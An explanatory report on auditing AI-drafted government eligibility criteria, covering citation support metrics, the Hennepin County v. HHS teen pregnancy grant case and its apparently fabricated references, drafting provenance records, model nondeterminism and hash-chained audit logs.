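# Auditing AI-drafted policy criteria: what human review and a second model can and cannot guarantee

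## AI-drafted policy criteria and the questions an audit can ask

A policy criterion is a stated test that determines who gets, loses or must do something under a public programme or rule. Examples include the income ceiling for a housing grant, the deadline for an appeal and the emission limit in a factory's licence. Officials usually derive these tests from a source text, such as a statute, regulation, guideline or scientific study. This takes judgement, because source texts tend to be general and officials have to decide specific cases.

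Public bodies now give part of this work to language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The drafting model is the one that writes a criterion or the reasons for it. In an audit, someone other than the drafter checks afterward how a criterion came about and whether it is right.

### From source text to decision

Someone drafts a criterion from the source text, and someone with legal authority, such as a minister or a grants board, adopts it. The criterion then binds people, and caseworkers or software apply it to each applicant. US federal rulemaking includes a public procedure between drafting and adoption. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, explains that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish its proposal, take comments and disclose the technical studies behind it.

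Adoption is also the step at which governments tend to say humans decide. The United Arab Emirates has announced one of the most ambitious schemes for AI in lawmaking, but according to the official portal UAE Legislation, human legislators still approve and issue regulations, and AI remains a supporting tool.

Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, places the drafting of legal text in policy formulation, the stage that turns problems into programmes, and eligibility screening in implementation, the stage that carries programmes out. In practice, drafting a criterion and applying it overlap. For example, France's family allowance fund used an algorithm to score individual benefit recipients for the risk of overpayment or fraud, but the choice of which attributes raised a score was already a policy criterion.

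The distinction still matters a good deal when looking for errors. If a drafter misstates a deadline, the mistake wrongs every household it shuts out, rather than the one household wronged when a caseworker misreads a payslip, and the caseworkers who enforce the deadline will be doing their jobs correctly.

### An invented example: the home-repair grant

Take an invented statute that sets up a grant for home repairs. Three of its provisions matter here:

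- Section 4(1): households with an income under 30,000 a year qualify.
- Section 4(2): renting households do not qualify, unless the lease makes them responsible for repairs.
- Section 7: applications must come within 24 months of the damage.

The agency in charge asks a drafting model for criteria that its staff can apply, each with its source. The model returns four.

| Criterion | Source given | Comparison with the statute |
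|---|---|---|
| C1: household income is under 30,000 a year | s.4(1) | Correct |
| C2: the applicant owns the home | s.4(2) | Drops the exception for tenants responsible for repairs |
| C3: the application comes within 12 months of the damage | s.7 | Misstates the source, which allows 24 months |
| C4: homes built before 1980 go first | none | A policy choice on which the statute is silent |

Suppose a tenant with an income of 22,000 applies. Her lease makes her responsible for repairs, and a storm damaged her roof 15 months ago. She qualifies under the statute but fails both C2 and C3. If the agency corrects the wrong deadline, she will still fail the other criterion, so a test of the correction on her file alone will show a refusal both before and after.

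The fault in C2 is an omission, meaning that no criterion reflects a requirement or exception in the source text. Omissions are hard to catch because they leave no wrong words to notice, whereas C3 contains a number that someone can look up.

### How a model comes to write "12 months"

A language model is a mathematical function whose settings developers have fitted to an enormous body of human writing. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

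P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". No term in the product measures whether the passage is true. Developers train models further to favour accurate answers, which makes such answers more likely, but the program still chooses likely tokens.

Suppose the draft so far reads "Applications must arrive within" and most grant schemes in the training data have a one-year limit. The model might give "12" a probability of 0.6 and "24" a probability of 0.2. It will then usually produce "12", in a well-formed sentence with a section number. Because the program normally picks the token partly by chance, a second run of the same request could produce the correct "24".

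A fluent statement that is false or made up is usually called a hallucination. C3 is mild compared with a gross case, such as a reference to a section that does not exist. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, says that how plausible such text looks is only loosely linked to how accurate it is, and that models sound confident whether or not they are right. This fluency is also a large part of the models' appeal to governments. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists four things models can do for policymakers (collect material, interpret it, synthesise it and draft) and says drafting is perhaps what they do best.

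In retrieval, a search component finds the passages in a collection of documents that best match the request and adds them to the text that the model continues. If that text includes the words of section 7, the model is far more likely to produce "24". Ascher expects models to do poorly on factually specific questions unless someone supplies the relevant material, so retrieval ought to help with a criterion tied to one particular statute.

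Retrieval helps only when the collection contains the relevant text. Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, points out in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) that Caribbean laws are often not systematically available online, which leaves AI tools to search news stories that mention the legislation. The search component can also cut a passage short. If it returns section 4(2) only up to the comma, the model receives an unconditional statement that renting households do not qualify, and C2 follows naturally.

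Even the right passage does not determine a model's answer. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, asked several models which of two bodies may review a budget that the French government adopts by ordinance, an open question in French law. The models relied on one freely available blog post by a well-known jurist. Some presented its answer as settled, while others reported that the debate was open. Most also cited a rival post but rarely used it for more than background. Charlotin concludes that models can cite the same source and still disagree. Good sourcing is therefore weaker evidence of a reliable answer than it seems.

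An agency can also give the draft and the statute to another model, called a checker model, and ask whether the draft follows from the statute. The checker model generates its verdict token by token, just as the first model generated the draft, so the verdict can be a hallucination too.

### Where governments use drafting models

The US federal government reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 for 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The count covers every kind of AI, not just drafting. The uses Ascher mentions include a Treasury tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts regulatory documents, and the Transportation Department's reported plan to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules.

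In April 2025 the UAE Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The government forecast that AI tools for research, drafting and evaluation would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The Cabinet has since approved 32 AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations, as the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* reports. On 30 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency began a trial of an application that drafts answers to parliamentary questions, which officials then finalise, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*.

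*Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sharp rise in AI-written amendments in the European Parliament, some of which refer to laws that do not exist.

Only some of these tools produce criteria in the strict sense. A transport rule becomes binding once the agency adopts it, but an answer to a parliamentary question binds nobody.

### Four questions

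Someone who sets out to audit the home-repair criteria could be asking any of four things:

1. What did the drafter and the model do?
2. Does the cited source support the text of each criterion?
3. Do the criteria, taken together, match the law as a whole?
4. Was the choice lawful, and do good reasons support it?

People who say that they have "checked" an AI draft often mean one of these and let their listeners assume the rest.

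An auditor who wants to know what the drafter and the model did needs the text's provenance, which is a record of its sources, prompts, model version, edits and approvals. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) recommends recording how a text was produced separately from how it was reviewed. It grades the review from E0, acceptance without review, through automated checks and partial or full human reading, to E4, structured validation such as independent checking of claims. Keeping the two records separate is sensible because a text can be polished even if nobody has read it.

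*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) proposes also recording passages that a system retrieved but then excluded or cut off for lack of room. Without this record, nobody could tell whether the exception in section 4(2) reached the drafting model. But a criterion can be false even if its record is complete. The logs might show that the prompt contained section 7 in full, that the model wrote "12 months" anyway, and that an official approved it a minute later. C1 would still be correct if the agency had lost every log.

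To test source support, the auditor starts from a criterion and reads the passage it cites. C1 passes. A quick look at section 7 is enough to show that C3 fails, and C4 cites no passage to check. A hurried reader will accept C2 because section 4(2) exists and excludes renting households, but the end of that sentence shows that the section does not support the criterion.

To check the criteria against the law as a whole, the auditor has to work in the opposite direction, from the statute to the criteria, and look for what is missing. This check reveals more than the lost exception. For example, a household that lives rent-free in a relative's house neither rents nor owns. Section 4 admits it if its income is low enough, but C2 excludes it. Rereading the lease exception would not reveal this. The auditor has to identify the households the statute admits and then test them against the criteria.

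This is also a much larger job. Checking source support for this draft takes at most four look-ups, but the law as a whole may include other statutes and years of court rulings. Ascher makes the same point about US rules, noting that an agency lawyer can decide whether a rule fits the holding of one case but would have a much harder time verifying a model's conclusion that the rule fits all relevant precedent.

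Comparing C4 with the statute cannot settle whether older homes should come first. This order affects only who waits if the fund can pay everyone, but it determines who gets a grant at all if the money runs out. The agency's power to set such an order is a legal question, but the choice of a house's age over income or the severity of the damage depends partly on evidence and partly on values. Skerry argues that rules are full of such value judgements and that AI cannot make them. A reader can accept the narrower point that somebody has to make the judgement and answer for it without sharing Public Citizen's opposition to AI at every stage of rulemaking.

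Courts can examine this question through the administrative record, the file of what an agency considered and why it decided as it did. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how US courts review that file for rationality and legality. A drafting model complicates the review because it can write equally persuasive paragraphs in favour of pre-1980 homes or newer ones in seconds, so the file may give reasons that no official ever held.

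### Auditability, transparency, explainability and accuracy

A drafting process is auditable if enough usable material remains for an outsider to retrace and test the work. This property is narrower than several others with similar names.

Transparency is openness about what happened. Stanciuc reports that rules from 2024 require European Parliament staff to label AI-assisted work, while members need not disclose that AI helped with an amendment. Labelling C3 "drafted with AI" would be transparent but would give an auditor almost nothing to test. A process can also be auditable while parts of it stay secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) relies on remote attestation, in which hardware signs a cryptographic statement of which software ran. An outsider can verify the statement without seeing inside the model. The paper acknowledges that this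 audit trail does not prevent discrimination, which depends on the training data and the scoring rubric, or make the human reviewers competent.

Explainability concerns why a model produced a given output. Medaglia says this is hard to explain because neural networks reach their results through layers of statistical correlations that people struggle to interpret. An auditor of C3 does not need this explanation, since section 7 shows the error whatever caused it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* considers a harder case, in which accountability depends on comprehensible records but AI reasoning is not comprehensible in the traditional forms. It argues that administration then needs a new form of record. How far this concern applies depends on whose reasoning the agency relies on. The model's inner workings matter much less if officials adopt C4 for reasons they have worked out and can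 defend than if they adopt it because the model recommended it.

Auditability is different from accuracy, though the two are easily confused. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) presents a system that turns data into news articles and keeps the code behind each statement. An automated check could trace 93% of the claims in the system's articles to their underlying evidence, against 25% in comparable articles by human journalists. The journalists had published no code, so the checker had to guess how they had reached their figures. The paper says that these percentages measure whether a claim can be traced, not whether it is true.

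Accuracy also needs a standard to measure against. In the experiment behind *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, an answer counted as correct if it matched human coders' labels, and the paper acknowledges that some of those labels may be wrong. The statute provides a better standard for C1, C2 and C3 but none for C4, so anyone scoring the whole draft for accuracy must either leave out C4 or judge it by the preferences of whoever built the test.

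## Citations to the source text

Three of the four home-repair criteria come with a section number, which will probably reassure an official who skims the column. But a citation shows that the source text backs a criterion only if four things are true.

1. The source exists.
2. It is the source that the citation names, with the right author, title, version and page or section.
3. It supports the statement.
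4. It supports all of the statement, including any numbers and any limits on who it covers.

A citation that meets all four conditions has citation support. The draft criteria fail at different points:

| Criterion | Source exists | Source is the one named | Supports the statement | Supports all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: income under 30,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C2: applicant owns the home | yes | yes | in part | no |
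| C3: within 12 months | yes | yes | no | no |
| C4: pre-1980 homes first | no citation | – | – | – |

C2 earns partial credit because section 4(2) does rule out most tenants.

Citation faithfulness is a separate property. A citation is faithful if the model used the passage to write the statement, rather than attaching it afterwards. A reviewer cannot tell this by reading the statute.

### What a program can settle

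A program can often establish that a source exists and is the one named. It looks up the section number in the official database of statutes, or the title, author and journal in a library index, and compares the details. A match is close to conclusive, but the weight of a failed search depends on how complete the index is, because an old pamphlet may be real and still missing from every catalogue.

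In exact-quotation matching, the agency tells the drafting model to copy the words it relies on for each criterion. A program then removes stray spaces and line breaks and reports whether the same string appears in the source text.

This would probably have exposed the error in C3. If the model copies "within 24 months" from section 7, a simple comparison of numbers would flag the mismatch with the 12 months in the criterion. If the model instead invents a quotation that says "within 12 months", the search won't find it in the source text.

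C2 would pass a literal search, because the words "renting households do not qualify" appear in section 4(2) exactly as quoted and the exception begins after the comma. The agency could require whole-sentence quotations, which would fix this case, but statutes often put an exception several sections away from the rule. A literal search also produces false alarms, because it rejects quotations that lawyers have openly altered with brackets and ellipses.

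Whether a cited passage supports a criterion depends on what both mean, so the answer is a judgement, whether it comes from a person or a checker model. For example, a reviewer may have to decide whether a rule about tenants justifies a test about ownership, or whether a study of adults applies to teenagers.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers summarise citation support with two fractions. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they stand beside. On a strict reading, where partial support does not count, the home-repair draft scores as follows:

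- Recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements = 1 (C1) ÷ 4 (C1, C2, C3, C4) = 1/4
- Precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations = 1 (C1) ÷ 3 (C1, C2, C3) = 1/3

Accepting C2's partial support would raise precision to 2/3. Recall would stay at 1/4 because it requires full support. A scorer might also argue that C4 is a policy choice and needs no source in the statute. Excluding C4 would raise recall to 1/3. Anyone who reports these numbers should therefore say how they treated partial support and which statements they counted.

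The agency can also easily raise precision without correcting the criteria. If it deletes the section number beside C3, precision rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but the unlawful 12-month deadline remains. Both fractions also count every statement equally, although a wrong deadline may shut out hundreds of households and a wrong form number may shut out none.

### Hennepin County v. HHS

In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered real grant criteria whose citations failed at the first step. Its 61-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) is the fullest account.

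The case concerns the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs. Congress has funded it since 2010 and provided $101 million for 2026. After administrative costs, three quarters of the money goes to Tier 1 grants, for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and a quarter to Tier 2 grants, for testing new approaches.

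On 23 June 2026 HHS published two notices of funding opportunity, one for each tier. Such notices consist largely of policy criteria because they set out what applicants must do to win a grant. These two required every programme to include "sexual risk avoidance" and "body literacy". Neither side disputed that the first term meant abstinence, and the second meant an understanding of how a healthy body works. Grantees had to teach the health risks of contraception and let parents withdraw their children from content that burdened their religious exercise. They also had to "align" with agency priorities against diversity programmes, "gender ideology" and anything that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors.

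Three days later HHS cancelled most of the existing grants (53 of 67, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, 2026). Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and the sex-education group SIECUS sued on 14 July.

#### The seven citations

The two notices cited seven articles between them. On 4 July, a legal assistant for the plaintiffs' lawyers tried to find all seven. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers, described the search in a sworn declaration filed with Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

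The assistant pasted each author, title and publication into Google and found exact matches for two articles. For the other five, she opened the contents pages of the journal issues, then the authors' CVs and their publication lists on PubMed and Google Scholar.

| Work as cited | Notice | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and others, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012 | Tier 1 | Not in that issue; no such title on Hall's CV |
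| Polis and Zabin, *Contraception*, 2012 | Tier 1 | Not in that issue; the pair published a similar title in another journal |
| Manhart and others, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | Both | Not in that issue; Manhart published a similar title in another journal |
| Klaus, Life Issues Institute, 2004 | Tier 1 | No match on the institute's website or in Klaus's PubMed list |
| Sinai and others, *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | Both | Not in that issue; similar title in another journal |
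| O'Donnell, *American Journal of Health Promotion*, 2009 | Both | Found |
| Hebert-Beirne and others, *Journal of Pediatric and Adolescent Gynecology*, 2017 | Tier 2 | Found |

Two of the seven, Hall and Klaus, therefore appear to be invented, and three are attributed to journals that did not publish them. Five of the six articles in the Tier 1 notice failed the search, compared with two of the four in the Tier 2 notice.

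None of this took medical knowledge. The assistant's relevant experience was in checking citations for legal briefs. One fault could be found without searching for the article. The notice put Hall's article on pages 1 to 8, but the print articles in that issue start at page 388.

The assistant worked for the side that stood to gain, but anyone can repeat the search because Talmor's declaration names the journal issues and lists most of the web pages. A journal's contents page lists everything in the issue, so it proves that Hall's article is not where the notice puts it. The evidence about Klaus is a little weaker, because an advocacy group's website might well lack something the group published in 2004.

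Correcting a citation may not make it good evidence, as the Manhart reference shows. Someone at HHS could have replaced it with the real article, which appeared in *Sexually Transmitted Diseases*. But the title in the notices ends with "Among Adolescents", while the real title describes sexual partnerships among urban 18-to-39-year-olds, so the real article would still be poor evidence about the teenagers the programme serves.

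Nobody challenged the two articles that were found, but this shows only that they exist as cited. The declaration does not examine whether they support the notices. The Hebert-Beirne article's title suggests that it measures what girls know about pelvic health, which is different from measuring pregnancies.

#### HHS's response and the question of AI

HHS's lawyers argued that the emergency timetable made a full discussion of the merits impossible. Judge Christopher Cooper repeatedly described the plaintiffs' evidence as unrebutted, and his opinion records no explanation from HHS of the citations. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that the department also did not answer the Washington Post's questions, and HHS did not immediately respond when Education Week (2026) asked about the ruling.

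Cooper wrote that the notices referred to studies that appeared not to exist, or not to support the claims they were cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That inference is reasonable. When a language model writes a reference from memory, the most likely tokens are real researchers' names, a title in their usual style and a journal in their field. The Polis and Zabin reference fits this pattern well. The title of their real article begins "Missed Conceptions or Misconceptions", while the notice gives "Missed Conception" followed by a different subtitle.

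It remains an inference, however. The court made no finding that anyone at HHS used a language model, and its opinion identifies no model, prompt or author. If a model was involved, it might have supplied only the footnotes or drafted the requirements as well, a difference that matters a great deal for understanding how the criteria came about.

People get references wrong too. The opinion itself places the 2026 appropriations act in volume 141 of the official series of statutes at one point and in volume 140 elsewhere. A one-digit error is much less suspicious than a citation to an article nobody can find, but it shows that we can't tell from an error alone whether a person or a model wrote the citation. That distinction doesn't matter for the narrower question of whether the evidence supports the criteria.

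#### The injunction and its grounds

The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case. They had to show that they would probably win, that without the order they would suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured them. Cooper concluded that the new policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the Administrative Procedure Act's term for decisions that an agency has not properly reasoned through or explained. He gave three groups of reasons.

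Key terms were too vague. Neither the notices nor the priorities they incorporated defined "gender ideology" or the "normalization" of sexual activity, so grantees had to guess what would make them lose their funding.

The policy also went against the evidence, overlooked important parts of the problem and served aims that Congress had not set. On the record before the court, abstinence-only teaching was generally ineffective at reducing teenage pregnancy, and Congress had already given it a separate $35 million. Even the Tier 1 notice described a "near absence" of education standards for body literacy, although Congress had reserved that tier for proven programmes. The apparently invented studies came up as part of the argument that body literacy had little science behind it.

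Finally, HHS had changed course without acknowledging it. It shortened grants from five years to two, dropped the expert review that used to identify effective programmes and gave bonus points to applicants who had never held a grant.

HHS's citation of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, described in the evidence section, deserves as much attention as the missing articles. HHS cited this 2025 Supreme Court decision to justify the parental opt-out. The case is real, so an automated check for fabricated references would have passed the citation. But the case concerned schools, and Cooper faulted HHS for not explaining why it should govern a programme that also operates outside them.

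The missing articles take up only one sentence and a supporting quotation in the ruling, and most of Cooper's reasons would stand if all seven articles were genuine. According to the headline on Vohnoutka's report, the judge found that HHS "used fake sources", but the opinion says only that the sources "appear" not to exist.

In his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Cooper barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because the Court of Federal Claims may have sole authority over them. He set the plaintiffs' security bond at one dollar.

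The plaintiffs then asked the court on 2 September to hold funds. HHS opposed the request, and the plaintiffs replied on 16 September. Georgetown Law's list of major filings ends on that date and includes neither a decision on the request nor a final judgment. By 22 October the county's lawyers were alleging that the administration had illegally awarded prevention funds, in unusual haste and out of public view, to a contractor with links to President Trump, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*.

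### Other government documents with fabricated references

HHS had faced a similar problem in May 2025, when a commission led by its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Vohnoutka recounts that at least 21 of the report's 522 footnotes led to dead links and several cited studies that do not exist. The evidence of AI use was more direct than in the grant notices, because the Washington Post found that some web addresses in the footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to references. HHS described the problems as minor citation and formatting errors and said the substance of the report was unchanged.

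Alaska's education commissioner used a model to draft a proposed policy on mobile phones in schools. The Alaska Beacon reported in 2024 that four of the draft's six citations were to studies that did not exist. The commissioner said that the citations were from a first draft and that corrected ones had gone to the state education board, but the Beacon found errors in the corrected version too.

Consultants can also introduce fabricated citations. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars for a review of Australia's welfare compliance system, after an academic noticed references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. CBC News found at least 15 apparently fabricated citations in a 2025 education plan for the Canadian province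 of Newfoundland and Labrador. South Africa's draft policy on AI also contained fabricated references.

The American health report and the Australian review advised governments, whereas the HHS notices determined who could get a grant. The American and Australian reports were both defended on the grounds that their conclusions survived the corrections. That may be true if enough genuine evidence remained, but it also suggests that the missing sources had done little to support those conclusions.

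### How often model citations support their statements

Early chatbots that wrote without looking up sources often invented references. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up the 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were made up. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

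With retrieval, the search component gives the model numbered passages, the model writes a number after each statement, and software turns the number into a link. If the software allows only these links, each one leads to something that exists. Anthropic's Citations feature, released in 2025, works similarly. Software extracts the quoted words from the documents the user supplied, so the pointer is always valid. Both methods still rely on the model to cite a passage that supports the statement.

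*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) proposed a test of whether a source supports a statement, called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement passes if a reasonable reader would agree with it when it is prefixed with "According to this source". For example, "According to section 7, applications must come within 12 months" fails if section 7 does not set that deadline.

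In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had human raters check the citations in answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). Answers that raters found more fluent and more useful tended to have worse citations, so judging a draft by how well it reads can mislead.

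Because human raters are slow, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the scoring in a benchmark called ALCE. To measure recall, a second model checks whether the cited passages together imply the statement. To measure precision, the program counts a citation as irrelevant if it cannot support the statement by itself and the remaining citations support the statement just as well. On one of the three sets of questions, which called for long explanations, even the best systems left about half of their statements without complete support.

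Studies from 2025 found better systems with the same weakness:

- Wu, Wu and colleagues, in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. The sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.
- Magesh and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools built on retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%.
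- Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, audited AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which write long reports with many sources. Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system.
- The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31%.

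Developers have since replaced most of these models, and an agency that buys a system now should expect it to do better. But none of these studies tested a model on turning a statute into eligibility rules, though the studies of legal tools came closest, so the agency should still ask for a measurement on its own kind of documents.

The percentages also have different denominators, since some are based on statements and others on whole answers. A small error rate per statement becomes a large error rate per document when the document has many statements. If each of the 20 criteria in a draft has a 95% chance of being fully supported, and errors occur independently, the chance that all 20 are fully supported is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

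Errors are probably not independent, though. In the study by Wu and colleagues, about 70% of GPT-4o's statements had support. If errors were independent, only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but about half of all answers were. Unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have clustered in some of them. An auditor who samples ten criteria from one document may therefore learn little about the next document.

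### What perfect citations leave open

Citation scores cover only the statements in the draft, so they cannot detect omissions. For example, if the agency deleted C2, C3 and C4 and kept only the income test, every remaining statement would have a citation that fully supports it, so recall and precision would both be 1. But the grant scheme would have no deadline and would admit every low-income tenant, contrary to sections 4(2) and 7.

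A drafter could also give C4 a citation, such as a sound study finding that roofs on houses built before 1980 fail more often. The study would fully support the statement that older houses need more repairs, but it would not show that their owners should come before poorer households in newer houses, because that ranking depends on the grant's purpose. A drafter can hide this gap by putting the finding and the ranking in one sentence with one footnote at the end.

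A genuine, correctly quoted source may also be wrong. A statute may have changed since the agency stored its copy, or later research may have overturned a study. A drafter can also choose sources selectively. HHS cancelled King County's grant partly because the county's materials did not mention health risks of birth control such as later infertility. According to the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a large body of research contradicts the idea that birth control causes later infertility. Cooper faulted the department for apparently not considering that research, an objection that accurate footnotes elsewhere in the notices would not have answered.

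## Records of how a draft was produced

The statute shows that C3's 12-month deadline is wrong, but not where the number came from. If the tenant with the damaged roof appeals, the agency can use its logs to explain the criterion only if the logs are complete, nobody has altered them, and a list of events amounts to an explanation. An agency can meet the first two conditions with some effort, but getting from events to an explanation is much harder.

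### What a full record holds

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single record that joins technical facts, such as the model version, to human decisions, such as approvals and waivers. For the home-repair criteria, such a record would need at least these items:

| Item | Audit question | Home-repair example |
|---|---|---|
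| Prompt | What did the official ask for? | Did the request mention exceptions? |
| System instructions (standing text that the software adds to every request) | What limits applied to the draft? | A rule to keep each criterion to one line could account for C2 |
| Model name and exact version | Which other drafts might share the fault? | Did the same version write other deadlines? |
| Retrieved passages, including any the software cut | What legal text did the model receive? | Did section 4(2) arrive whole? |
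| Settings | How much did chance affect the wording? | Could a second run have produced "24"? |
| Output before editing | Did the fault come from the model? | Was "12 months" already there? |
| Human edits, with names and times | Who changed what? | Did an official add C4? |
| Approval | Who adopted the text, and on what authority? | Did the grants board see all four criteria? |

The unedited output is easy to lose, because officials tend to paste it into a document and work on it there. Without it, the agency can't tell a model's mistake from a typing error. If the model correctly wrote "24 months" and an official mistyped it, a better model wouldn't prevent the error. Prompts can also become evidence in court, as they did in litigation over cancelled US humanities grants.

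Many organisations have most of these items somewhere. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators then have to piece together the model version, prompt templates and approvals from configuration files, engineering logs and email threads. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, notes that no standard format exists for records of individual outputs. It also gives a reason not to rely on a vendor's published documentation, which describes the model at its release. New prompts, further training or a different document collection may have changed the system since then.

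### Why a rerun can produce a different draft

If an auditor tests the log by running the same prompt again and gets "12 months", the log appears to account for the error. A different result wouldn't show that the log is wrong, because the output may well change even if every entry is accurate.

One reason is sampling, the partly random choice of each token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If the model gives token *i* a probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is:

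pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

In the earlier example, "12" had a probability of 0.6 and "24" had 0.2. If "18" has the remaining 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so "12" rises to about 0.82 and "24" falls to about 0.09. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the draft more repeatable, but in this case it also makes the wrong number, "12", more likely to appear.

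An agency that wants some variety can instead fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed controls only the randomness of sampling and does not remove small numerical differences in how servers run the model.

Those differences come from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model uses to write an agency's draft.

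Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the same prompt can produce many different texts even at temperature 0. A large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and once one token differs, everything after it can differ too.

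Rounding can also matter when temperature is above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding barely changed probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8. The model's 0.6 probability for "12" falls in that range.

Engineers can fix the numerical problem. When Thinking Machines Lab made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for the same work from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproduction a tractable engineering problem and describes LLM-42, an approach that uses less computation because it does the extra work only for requests that need it.

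An agency that rents a model depends on its vendor for all this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes. The fingerprint can show that the configuration changed, but it can't restore the old one. Vendors also withdraw models, and a model's accuracy can change while its name stays the same. An agency can protect itself by running a model whose files it can download and keep, provided it also keeps the software that runs the model.

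A rerun that fails to reproduce the logged output is therefore weak evidence that the log is false, and the agency should store the original output rather than rely on regenerating it. Many reruns are more useful than one. If 18 of 30 runs produce "12 months", the error was not a one-off, and other deadlines drafted with the same set-up are worth checking.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An agency that stores the hash of its copy of the statute can later prove which text it used.

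In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 5 records that an official approved the criteria after one minute, and someone changes the time to two hours. The stored hash no longer matches the entry. If that person recalculates the hash, it no longer matches the copy included in entry 6. Correcting entry 6 causes the same mismatch in entry 7, and so on to the end of the log.

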